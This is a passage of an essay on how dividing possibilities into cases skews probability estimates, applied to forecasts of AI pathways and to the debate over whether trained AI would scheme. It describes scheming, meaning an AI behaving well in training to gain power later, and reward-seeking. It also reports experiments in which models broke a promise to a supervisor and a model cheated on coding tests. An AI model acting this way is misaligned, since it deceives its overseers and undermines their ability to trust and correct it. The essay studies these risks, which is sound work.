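For the job applicant, equal shares would be 50% under one wording and 10% under the other, a gap of 40 points. The average answers differed by 12.4 points, or 31% of that gap. In the weekday question, equal shares favour the many-case wording because five of the seven days are weekdays, and the answers moved that way too. This makes it unlikely that the wording simply lowers every estimate.

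These weights probably understate how strongly a division into cases influences estimates, because many people ignored the division their wording suggested. About a third of those who saw the two-case wording about Sunday still gave an answer near 1/7.

The effects were weaker in the replication than in the original study, and some did not replicate. The IBM difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and the lacrosse difference was statistically significant on one test but not on another. The effect on a betting question did not replicate at all. Participants could take $10 for certain or $50 if IBM's shares rose most. In the original study, 23% chose the risky option with the two-case wording and 11% with the other. In the replication, 21% and 24% did, a slight difference in the opposite direction.

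Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, using a criterion they had to extend after collecting the data. FORRT's replication atlas records the outcome as mixed. "Mostly successful" seems fair for everyday probability questions, but the replication does not support the claim that changing the wording alters what people do with money.

*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (2020) reports a related experiment in which participants at a liberal arts college, many of whom received financial aid, divided aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households but also spread the money across whatever brackets they were shown. Redrawing the brackets greatly changed the amount for households earning $75,000 or less. A government that divides its preparation money among a list of AI scenarios could make the same mistake.

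### Markets and experts

In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) tested whether traders with something to gain correct each other's mistakes. They studied prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 35 cents, the price implies a probability of about 35%.

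In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided each range of results into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one trading group and the highest two for the other, so each group saw three. A summary by The Journalist's Resource gives the prices for the temperature in Münster. Traders who saw "20 to 23.9 degrees" and "24 degrees or more" priced them at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.85. Traders who saw "20 degrees or more" as a single contract priced it at 0.707.

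On average, the two separate intervals together cost more than the merged one, by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance. Each list had three intervals, so equal shares would give the two separate intervals 2/3 and the merged one 1/3, a difference of 1/3. Dividing the price differences by 1/3 gives implied weights on equal shares of about 45%, 69% and 80%, much higher than most of those in Ding and Feldman's experiment.

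The results probably differ because traders saw an explicit list, while Ding and Feldman changed only the wording of a question. Ding and Feldman suggest that partition dependence may be weaker in financial judgements, because both of their share-price questions failed. That is hard to believe, since finance had the largest gap in the market experiment.

In a longer experiment, 456 players spent several weeks trading contracts on how many games basketball teams would win and how many goals football teams would score. Their own probability estimates were higher when intervals were listed separately than when they were merged, by a median of 20 percentage points in basketball and 15 in football. The bias persisted despite the extra time and steady supply of results.

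Sonnemann and colleagues also studied markets they hadn't designed. In 153 markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned towards equal probabilities. In horse races, bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran. Beating four horses is easier than beating ten, so Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* isn't quite right to explain this by saying that a horse's chance of winning doesn't depend on how many others are running. The relevant comparison is between how bettors rate long shots and how often such horses win. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no other single theory explains all four sets of results. Perhaps different theories explain different ones, but the two experiments are good evidence on their own.

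Detailed scenarios can also distort the judgement of experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists worked through ways that Canada and Japan might change or stay the same. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than people committed to one big theory. They were good at imagining how each scenario could happen, and gave too much probability to too many of them.

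Scaling the estimates back to 100% doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a forecaster gives gradual and sudden arrivals 50% each, then imagines three gradual scenarios in detail and gives each 25%. The total is now 125%. Dividing every estimate by 1.25 puts gradual arrivals at 60%, ten points higher than before, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

### How large the effect might be for AI pathways

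None of these experiments used a list of pathways to superintelligence, so the size of the effect there has to be inferred. Splitting scaling into three entries raises the gradual share of the DeepMind list from 2/4 to 4/6, or by 17 points. The formula says that a forecaster's estimate would rise by *w* times that amount:

| Weight on equal shares | Where a similar weight appeared | Rise in P(gradual) |
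|---|---|---|
| 4% | IBM question | 0.7 points |
| 31% | Job applicant | 5 points |
| 45% | Weather markets | 7.5 points |
| 80% | Finance markets | 13 points |

A shift of 5 to 13 points seems most plausible for people who see an explicit list and know little about AI. Fox and Clemen's results suggest that specialists should have a lower *w*. However, specialists mostly know about current AI systems, and nobody has been able to learn from watching a superintelligence arrive, as participants could from watching coloured shapes. Even an expert on chips may therefore start from equal shares when asked which of four pathways will matter most.

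Even a 13-point shift is smaller than the 17-point shift the counting rule would produce. Asking people to judge the probabilities is therefore better than counting, but their answers may still depend a good deal on how many items are on the list.

### Remedies

Asking people for the probability that an event won't happen, as well as the probability that it will, does little to protect against the list's influence. When Ding and Feldman did this, most pairs of answers added up to about 100% on average, but the wording shifted both answers. Someone could therefore pass this consistency check and still be badly influenced by the list. Asking for a lower and an upper probability instead of one number doesn't solve the problem either. Two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that these ranges also depended on the partition.

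Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities seems to help a little. Tversky and Koehler found that when people estimated how many cases fell under each description, rather than its probability, the sum of the parts exceeded the whole by less. A forecaster could ask, "Of 100 worlds that build superintelligence, in how many does scaling contribute most?" But participants in the fault-tree experiment also imagined 100 cases and still overlooked most of what was missing from the tree.

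A better method is to ask the same question with different lists. Suppose a forecaster gives scaling 35% when it is one of DeepMind's four pathways and 45% when the choices are "scaling" and "something else". If the formula holds,

0.35 = (1 − *w*) × *e* + *w*/4
0.45 = (1 − *w*) × *e* + *w*/2.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *w*/4 = 0.10, so *w* is 40%. Substituting that into either line gives an *e* of about 42%, which is the estimate without the list's effect. The correction is sensitive to small changes in the answers. If the second answer had been 40%, *w* would be 20% and *e* would be 37.5%.

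Averaging the two answers gives 40%, which is close to 42% in this case. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one list, but it doesn't remove the pull towards equal shares, and someone still has to choose which lists to include. For example, adding a third list with scaling as one of six entries would give an answer of about 32% under the same formula and lower the average to 37%.

For a continuous quantity, such as the gap between AGI and superintelligence, a forecaster can keep the number of categories fixed and move a boundary. They might ask for the probability that the gap is between two and five years, with one category below that range and another above it, and then ask again with a range of two to seven years. Both questions have three categories, so the equal-share term is the same in each, and subtracting one answer from the other removes it. Decision analysts have tested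 a method based on this idea, and their preliminary results suggest that it reduces partition dependence.

People may remember their first answer and adjust the second to match, which would hide the effect. Language models avoid this problem if each question goes to a fresh copy with no record of the others. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used automated questions to check, among other things, whether a model's probability for "A or B" equals its probability for A plus its probability for "B but not A". Less consistent models also tended to make less accurate forecasts. These checks don't isolate the pull towards equal shares, but similar ones could, by varying the number of pathways on a list.

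The cleanest test with human forecasters is to give different lists to randomly chosen groups and compare their average estimates. Individual answers in Ding and Feldman's study typically varied by 18 to 33 points around the average. If answers varied by 25 points, a survey would need about 400 people per list to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point shift. A panel of twenty AI specialists is too small for this, so its organisers would do better to give every member two quite different lists, some weeks apart, and publish both sets of answers.

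## The dispute over counting the possible goals of AI systems

The fullest debate about counting in AI concerns goals instead of pathways. Researchers disagree about whether a trained AI system would *scheme*, meaning behave well in training in order to gain power later. Some think scheming is likely because far more goals would lead a system to scheme than to behave well for any other reason. This argument applies the counting rule to goals, and it is easier to check than the version about pathways because people train neural networks all the time and can compare the results with the rule's predictions.

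### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives the best-known version. He imagines an AI system that pursues goals, understands its own training and scores well in it. Its developers use *gradient descent*, which improves a neural network through many small changes to its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Suppose they reward the system for collecting gold coins in each training session. Four kinds of system could score well:

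- one that wants gold coins, as the developers intended;
- one that wants something that nearly always comes with gold coins;
- one that wants the reward itself;
- a schemer, which wants something else in the long run and collects coins as a way to gain power.

Every kind of system except the schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, since power would help with any of them. So more of the possible systems that score well are schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

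The argument assumes that scheming is a good strategy, which Carlsmith doubts. For example, training might keep changing a system's goals however well it performs, in which case good behaviour would not protect those goals.

He also doesn't endorse the last step, which he calls the *strict counting argument*. He objects that it treats every individual system as equally likely to come out of training, when training might favour one kind of system as a whole. Suppose we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. Even if his area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he might still prefer Mexican food.

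A huge ratio may also be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the possibilities, 100 steps' worth of selection for non-schemers would cancel that ratio, and he thinks training a very large model may take more than a million steps. A fairly slight preference for non-schemers would therefore be enough, though the example doesn't show that training favours them.

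He finds one version persuasive, the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be many ways for a system to scheme and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will prevent it. The number of goals matters, because he wouldn't give the same weight to a single specific goal, such as an AI behaving well only to get its developers a pay rise. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and wonders whether scheming seems likely to him because people around him discuss it so much. That would be an example of the availability effect that psychologists found with fault trees.

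Like pathways, goals can easily be divided in different ways. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the usual category of reward-seekers leaves out some similar AIs. An AI might want high reward in the current session, reinforcement of each separate action, or to be deployed. Listing these separately turns Carlsmith's four kinds into six.

| Possibilities treated as equally likely | Chance of scheming |
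|---|---|
| Every individual goal | close to 100% |
| The system schemes or it doesn't | 50% |
| Carlsmith's four kinds | 25% |
| Six kinds | 17% |

Carlsmith's own estimate is also about 25%, for a goal-directed system somewhat better than humans and trained by the standard methods of the time. He reached it by weighing many considerations, so the match with the table is a coincidence.

One could make the hazy version more exact by dividing confidence between two of these rows. Someone who gives 10% to counting goals and 90% to counting the four kinds gets 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25%, or 32.5%. An even split gives 62.5%. Carlsmith doesn't assign such weights, and his argument doesn't determine what they should be.

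### The memorisation parody

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network can fit its training examples by finding the general rule, or by memorising the answers and giving arbitrary outputs on other inputs. Far more functions fit the examples the second way, so the reasoning implies that, other things equal, training should produce networks that memorise and then fail on new examples.

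They work this out for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. About 10^430,096,561 functions get all 992 examples right. A function picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right on any other problem. The share that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. But real networks trained on this task learned to add numbers that weren't in their training examples.

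Ordinary training avoids the bad functions even though networks can represent them, as Belrose and Pope show with experiments in which researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but did no better than guessing on others. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while nearby settings of the parameters fitted the training examples just as well but scored below 53%, where guessing would get 50%.

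This seems decisive against the strict argument as a general method, because that argument implies a prediction about training that is wrong by an enormous margin. Its effect on the hazy argument is less clear. Belrose and Pope also write a hazy parody, in which the many ways to memorise give memorisation "substantive weight", and say that evidence has since refuted it. But giving weight to an outcome that doesn't happen isn't always a mistake.

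Their second objection is to the principle of indifference. Coins and dice seem to support it only because people make them symmetrical and choose them for that reason. A die could in principle land at any angle, but it almost never lands balanced on a corner. They add that most philosophers consider the principle's paradoxes enough reason to reject it.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of a counting argument can't support nearly so strong a conclusion, because removing a reason to expect something is not evidence against it. They also give some direct reasons to doubt that scheming would arise. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly at a subtle sign that it could escape. This is suggestive,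 though a language model also has to change its answer when a single "not" is added to a long question.

### Does an AI have a goal to count?

One could defend counting goals while rejecting the count of functions. Huemer's rule spreads probability evenly over whatever is most basic in explanation. If goals explain behaviour, the rule could justify assigning equal probability to each goal but not to each behaviour. The memorisation parody, which counts functions, would then not refute the argument that counts goals.

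Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, and they argue that it wouldn't help anyway, because goals aren't basic. In their view, a network learns many habits for particular situations, and a "goal" is a summary people may give of the resulting behaviour.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope think that generating more plans would turn up ones that exploit errors in the second network, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate. Someone who describes the system's goal as avoiding lawsuits might instead expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery if it became powerful enough.

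Carlsmith answered that people clearly have goals in a stronger sense. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he has that aim in mind when he buys it. An AI that reasons strategically about explicit aims would have goals in the same sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only as a manner of speaking.

Belrose later explained that the essay wasn't meant to deny that some AI systems are well described as having goals. The section was meant to prevent people from using Huemer's rule to defend the strict count. Someone who rejects that rule can therefore reject the strict count without deciding whether AI systems have inner goals.

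### What the count should run over

The AI researcher Alex Turner, who had seen a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, used the same parody but argued that both arguments fail for a different reason, because they count the wrong things. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. A sound argument would have to estimate how much of the space of settings leads to scheming. Turner thinks anyone who could do that could probably make fundamental contributions to deep learning theory.

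He limits his criticism to systems that learn mainly by predicting text and then get light training from human feedback. He excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. This exclusion is large because laboratories now use so much reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned reward.

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay objected that they quote an argument Carlsmith explains but doesn't defend, and that Carlsmith warns against applying the principle of indifference without considering what training favours. The objection is fair to the opening of their essay, though they discuss the hazy version of the argument later.

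Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive AI Carlsmith draws on, made a mathematical objection. He agrees that counting functions is invalid, but says that counting programs or parameter settings instead predicts learning correctly. In a toy network with 100 parameters that can each be on or off, 2^80 settings produce a simple function that depends on 20 parameters, because the other 80 can have any values. Only 2^50 settings produce a complicated function that depends on 50 parameters, so the simple function has 2^30 (about a billion) times as many settings.

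Addition works in roughly the same way. Storing 992 separate answers takes about 14,000 bits, but a routine for adding digit by digit can be much shorter. If networks resemble random draws from the settings that fit the training data, most of them will learn to add. The memorisation parody therefore doesn't refute this kind of count.

People disagree about whether a preference for simplicity favours schemers. A commenter defending the counting argument wrote that counting and simplicity are two ways of expressing the same idea. There are many possible long-term goals, so an instruction to pursue whichever one happens to be there takes less space to specify than an instruction to be helpful. But a schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that behaving well now will bring it power later. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs any advantage of a simpler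 goal.

Another commenter asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. Counting works for lottery tickets because each ticket has the same chance of winning. The reply was that one can still count by multiplying the number of cases of each type by their relative probability. That correctly applies the law of total probability, but all the difficulty is in determining the weights.

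The same sceptic pointed to an experiment with a video game. A system trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training sessions fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have fitted those sessions, but the system learned the intended one. This is encouraging about simple goals, though a system in a coin game can't work out that it is in training and pretend to have the intended goal.

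Hubinger's earlier version of the argument shows how hard the weights are to estimate. He compared three kinds of well-behaved AI to Christ, who wants what God wants, Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well for fear of punishment and could otherwise want anything. He counted one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals. A commenter sympathetic to this kind of argument objected that the count of one Christ is wrong, because many different parameter settings amount to the same network. Turner reports that Hubinger agrees nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count effectively. Hubinger's reply therefore preserves the form of the argument but doesn't provide a probability.

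*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves a result about which strategies a version of Bayesian updating would concentrate on. These depend on the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the required standard rises. The theory predicts that training will move from simple strategies that perform badly to complicated ones that perform well, as happened in a small grid-based game. A similar calculation for scheming would need a way to recognise schemers among the settings of a large language model.

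### What counting gets right about Bob

Carlsmith's main reply to Belrose and Pope is that people can't do without something like the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems reasonable to start by giving each resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though this probability doesn't come from a coin toss or a die roll. He asks what principle Belrose and Pope would use instead, and whether it would still justify ignoring the number of possible schemers.

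Carlsmith also returns to Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants gives a 91% chance that Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday, and counting cuisines gives 33%. Carlsmith doesn't choose a number but thinks the chance should be "hefty". Then we learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses, so counting venues would have wrongly favoured the cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our minds much about the restaurant, and he thinks the success of neural networks at learning general rules is similarly weak evidence about scheming.

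This is a good defence of starting with some uncertainty. But the restaurant example works because we know restaurants need customers, so a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants probably has many people who like Chinese food. We could infer almost nothing about Bob from 1,000 restaurants that existed only as names on a list. The goals a philosopher can describe are like that list, because no similar fact connects their number with how often training produces them.

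Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about training would quickly outweigh any count. He invited Belrose and Pope to develop their case that training disfavours schemers, and he considers that work more useful than settling whether the principle of indifference is sound.

Other commenters said that networks avoid memorising their training examples only because researchers spent years developing techniques, known as regularisation, that discourage overfitting. Early networks often overfitted. By analogy, the first AI systems capable of scheming might scheme until somebody learned how to stop them.

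The history supports the idea that good results took effort, which is a fair objection to using today's networks as evidence about what happens by default. The analogy is also worrying because scheming would be harder to detect than memorisation. Researchers can easily detect memorisation by testing a network on examples it hasn't seen, but a schemer would behave well on tests, so people might not find out that their first attempts had failed.

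### Bertrand's paradox and friendly goals

In May 2026 the LessWrong post *Counting arguments in AI safety* applied Bertrand's paradox about random chords to AI goals. Counting goals requires reducing complicated minds to something simple enough to list. The post compares this to making a flat map, and says the reduction may distort the share of dangerous goals just as a Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The author distrusts confident predictions about AI's motives from both optimists and pessimists, and doesn't infer that AI is safe.

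One commenter objected that the choice of projection matters little if nearly all projections give the same answer. The commenter argued that, of all the possible parameter settings of an enormous network, a small fraction would make it superintelligent, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would make it friendly. Making friendliness likely would therefore require building very specific information into the probabilities. The commenter also asked whether the author would give even odds that a superintelligence will spend its time building anime cat-girls.

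This is a strong objection, and it shows a real difference between goals and pathways. Splitting one of DeepMind's pathways into three changed the chance of a gradual arrival from 50% to 33% or 67%, depending on which pathway was split. But if only one goal in 10^9999 is friendly, a figure the commenter made up, splitting a few categories of goals would barely change the probability of a friendly one.

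The author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet animals that clever usually have legs, because natural selection favours legs. A property can therefore be common among the results even if it is very rare among the possibilities. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that reliably produces AI that won't kill people, and the difficulty can't be inferred from the rarity of friendly goals.

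Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* develops the same comparison with creationism at length. Creationists calculate the odds against a working protein assembling by chance, but evolution keeps whatever works and modifies it. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other is fairly easy. Developers likewise start from human writing and earlier AI systems rather than drawing minds at random. Gyges thinks it is hard to see how small steps would suddenly go very wrong unless researchers had badly misjudged their existing systems. Researchers might well misjudge a system that was hiding its goals.

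The two sides of the LessWrong exchange ended closer than they began. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence. The commenter, again using invented numbers, started with the 1 in 10^9999 chance of friendliness, raised it to about 20% for a system built on a model trained to predict text, and then to perhaps 50% after further training. The commenter acknowledged that these estimates depend almost entirely on what training does.

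### Studying the training instead

Researchers can partly observe what training does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader* rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. This dependence is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that aims for a high score from its grader acts the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend.

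To test whether the model serves users or seeks reward, the researchers changed its beliefs by training two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Each copy should use the marks its users prefer if the model serves users, or the marks its grader rewards if it seeks reward. The researchers measured how much more often one copy used single quotation marks than the other.

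The team applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. Their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

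A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

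Both versions had the same number of possible goals, so no way of counting those goals could have predicted the change between them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. It also detected a large change in a Redwood Research model whose training had taught it to cheat on coding tests. The main results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also say that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs.

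Reward-seeking is also not the same as scheming. Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, and only the second could be a schemer. In October 2026, Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind much of this work, published evidence closer to scheming in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A schemer would have to think about how its actions in training affect its later behaviour, but a model with good goals might do so too.

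### Why starting shares matter less than selection

A simple model of selection helps to explain why a count can mislead by so much. Suppose a trait starts out rare, and each step of training multiplies its odds by a fixed ratio *r*. After *n* steps,

odds = starting odds × *r*^*n*.

The table gives the number of steps before the trait is as likely as not.

| Growth in the odds per step | Starting odds of 1 to a million | Starting odds of 1 to a billion |
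|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 20 | 30 |
| 10% | 145 | 218 |
| 1% | 1,389 | 2,083 |

Making the trait a thousand times rarer increases the number of steps by only half. Cutting its advantage from 10% to 1% makes the process take almost ten times as long, and a trait with a disadvantage will dwindle however common it was at first. Real training is more complicated, since a trait's advantage can change as the model improves, and a trait that never appears can't be rewarded. But the trait's starting share, which counting tries to estimate, often matters less than its advantage.

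*Physics of RL* reaches a related result in a mathematical toy model of reward-seeking. Even when reward-seeking starts out less likely, it still dominates by the end of training if the variety of tasks increases enough. Intuitively, this is because working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while a task-specific trick helps with only one.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on real training runs. The measurements are meant to give researchers a common basis for testing such arguments, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Measuring these pressures is a considerable improvement on comparing the sizes of hypothetical sets of goals.

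Training pressure can also favour traits that people want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial behaviour in realistic scenarios. They found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. A model that had only learned what graders like might also score well on such tests, so applying the changed-beliefs method to these models would be useful.

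### From goals to pathways

The dispute's most direct lesson for counting pathways is that a count needs some connection with the process that produces the outcome. Training produces an AI system's goals, while a mix of research results, money and chip supplies decides which pathway succeeds, and investors don't choose at random among the pathways DeepMind lists.

Carlsmith's restaurant example suggests one case in which the number of entries should matter a little. He notes that a cuisine with more restaurants will have more variation in quality, so its best restaurant may be better. Similarly, ten teams trying different new architectures are more likely to produce a success than one team. This is a reason to count separate attempts, with allowance for whatever they have in common, but not to count the same attempt again when it appears under another heading.

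Hubinger's repair is harder to apply to pathways, because they have no equivalent of a network's parameter settings. Those settings form a definite set that training moves through, so there is at least something to measure.

Pathways to superintelligence also can't be tested with experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues, who could compare an early model with a late one and run the same task hundreds of times with different beliefs. Nobody can rerun the arrival of superintelligence with more chips to see whether scaling gets there first. But forecasters can look for early signs of which pathway is progressing fastest, such as the share of AI research that AI systems already do.

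Researchers could also test the counting rule on past inventions, as Belrose and Pope tested it on neural networks. They could collect lists of proposed routes to each invention, written before anyone had succeeded, and check how often the outcome shared by most routes was the one that happened. For powered flight, the list might include flapping wings, gliders with engines and lighter-than-air craft. Choosing the lists fairly would be difficult, since people tend to remember the ones that included the successful route.

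## Reporting a number, a range or neither

A forecaster who has counted the pathways, divided them differently and judged each one separately will probably have several answers. The running example has given 33%, 50%, 60% and 67% for a gradual arrival. The forecaster can publish one of these figures, a range, or no probability. The best choice depends on what readers will do with the answer and on whether any observed cases support it.

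### The argument from betting

The usual argument for reporting a single number is that people have to act on some probability whether or not they state one. Suppose a government can spend $30 million to prevent $100 million of damage that only a sudden arrival of superintelligence would cause. If it spends the money, it is acting as if the probability of a sudden arrival is above 30%, and if it doesn't, it is acting as if the probability is below that.

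Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made bets the basis for measuring belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if superintelligence arrives gradually. Someone who would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 60 cents gives that outcome a probability of 60%. De Finetti showed that people whose prices break the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens.

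A forecaster who applies the counting rule to different lists fails this test. When the list splits scaling into three pathways, the rule gives 67%, so the forecaster buys the ticket for 67 cents. When the list splits recursive improvement instead, the rule gives 33%, so the forecaster sells the same ticket for 33 cents. The two trades lose the forecaster 34 cents however superintelligence arrives.

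This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't determine which number to use. Someone who consistently gives a gradual arrival a probability of 95% is as safe from a guaranteed loss as someone who consistently gives it 5%. We also learn less from a choice than from a stated probability, because the government that spends its $30 million might put the probability of a sudden arrival at 35% or 90%.

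The argument also assumes that people must take one side of every bet. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) contrasts this with one-sided betting, where people may decline both sides. Someone can then use the two ends of a range as their prices, buying the ticket for up to 30 cents and selling it only for 90 cents or more, and can't be forced into a guaranteed loss.

A single number is still defensible when somebody has to divide a fixed budget or when a later calculation needs one input. If the number comes from counting pathways, it is best to call it a working assumption and publish the list of pathways with it.

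### Ranges that survive a new division

*Imprecise probability* represents a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. The members' lowest and highest probabilities give the range, and every member updates on new evidence.

The committee could allow every possible set of weights for the pathways. The earlier conditional probabilities ran from 0.3 for recursive improvement to 0.9 for scaling, so the range is 30% to 90%. Splitting scaling into three parts that each keep the 0.9 doesn't change this range.

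This range depends on the conditional probabilities, which someone has to defend, but not on how many headings the list has. It also leaves out undescribed pathways. If a catch-all for those pathways could have a weight of up to 20%, and nobody knows whether they would be gradual, the range widens to between 24% and 92%. With no limit on the catch-all's weight, the range is 0% to 100%.

### Walley's bag of marbles

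In *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996), the statistician Peter Walley develops a model for situations where nobody can list the possibilities in advance. He considers a closed bag of marbles of unknown colours and asks how likely the next marble is to be red. He requires that the answer not depend on how one divides up the colours. A forecaster would likewise want a probability that doesn't depend on how one divides up the pathways.

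His *imprecise Dirichlet model* resembles the rule of succession, which adds imaginary observations to the real ones. Suppose there are *s* imaginary observations and a share *t* of them are successes. After *k* real successes in *n* trials, the probability of success next time is

(*k* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*).

Walley fixes *s* but lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1. The probability therefore ranges

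from *k* / (*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*).

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a tutorial, suggests setting *s* to 1 or 2, because a larger value makes the ranges too wide to be useful and a value near zero makes them overconfident. With *s* = 2, the results are:

| Record | Range for the next case |
|---|---|
| No cases | 0% to 100% |
| 1 red marble in 6 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
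| 8 gradual technologies in 10 | 67% to 83% |
| 80 gradual technologies in 100 | 78% to 80% |

The formula doesn't include the number of categories, so splitting "sudden" into five kinds doesn't change the range for "gradual". The split divides the imaginary observations for "sudden" among the five kinds without changing their total, and the model already allows every way of dividing up the imaginary observations.

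With six categories, the rule of succession gave 56% for the same record of 8 in 10. That is below Walley's range because the rule adds six imaginary observations, while Walley's method adds two however many categories there are.

Pathways are categories, like colours, so it would be a mistake to enter them into the formula as trials. Treating DeepMind's list as two successes in four trials gives a range of 33% to 67%, but splitting scaling into three pathways changes the range to 50% to 75%. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence arrive, so *k* and *n* are both zero and the range is 0% to 100%.

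*Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) cites Walley's proof that only one coherent model of prior ignorance treats all categories alike and is unaffected by redividing them. That model gives a range of 0% to 100% to every event that is neither certain nor impossible. Someone who has only a list of pathways can therefore eliminate partition dependence completely only by reporting that range, which gives no information about the probability.

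Past technologies can serve as trials, and a range of 67% to 83% would be useful, but it assumes that superintelligence belongs to the same population as those technologies, which people who expect a sudden arrival deny. Walley's formula also assumes that observers classify every case correctly. If a technology recorded as sudden might really have been gradual, the record doesn't rule out that all technologies are gradual, and committee members who started out almost certain of that can stay almost certain. Likewise, if a technology recorded as gradual might have been sudden, members who started out almost certain that all technologies are sudden can stay so. The range therefore remains 0% to 100% however many cases there are. Historians' judgements about sudden jumps are fallible, so a forecaster who uses this formula treats them as more reliable than they are.

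The model's range can also be too narrow for events that have never happened. After 99 inventions without a human extinction, the model's range for the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0% to 2%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), a study of failures that disable several components at once, concludes that with *s* = 2 the model learns too fast when the count is zero. The study recommends asking experts for bounds instead of starting from near-ignorance.

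### Can evidence narrow the range?

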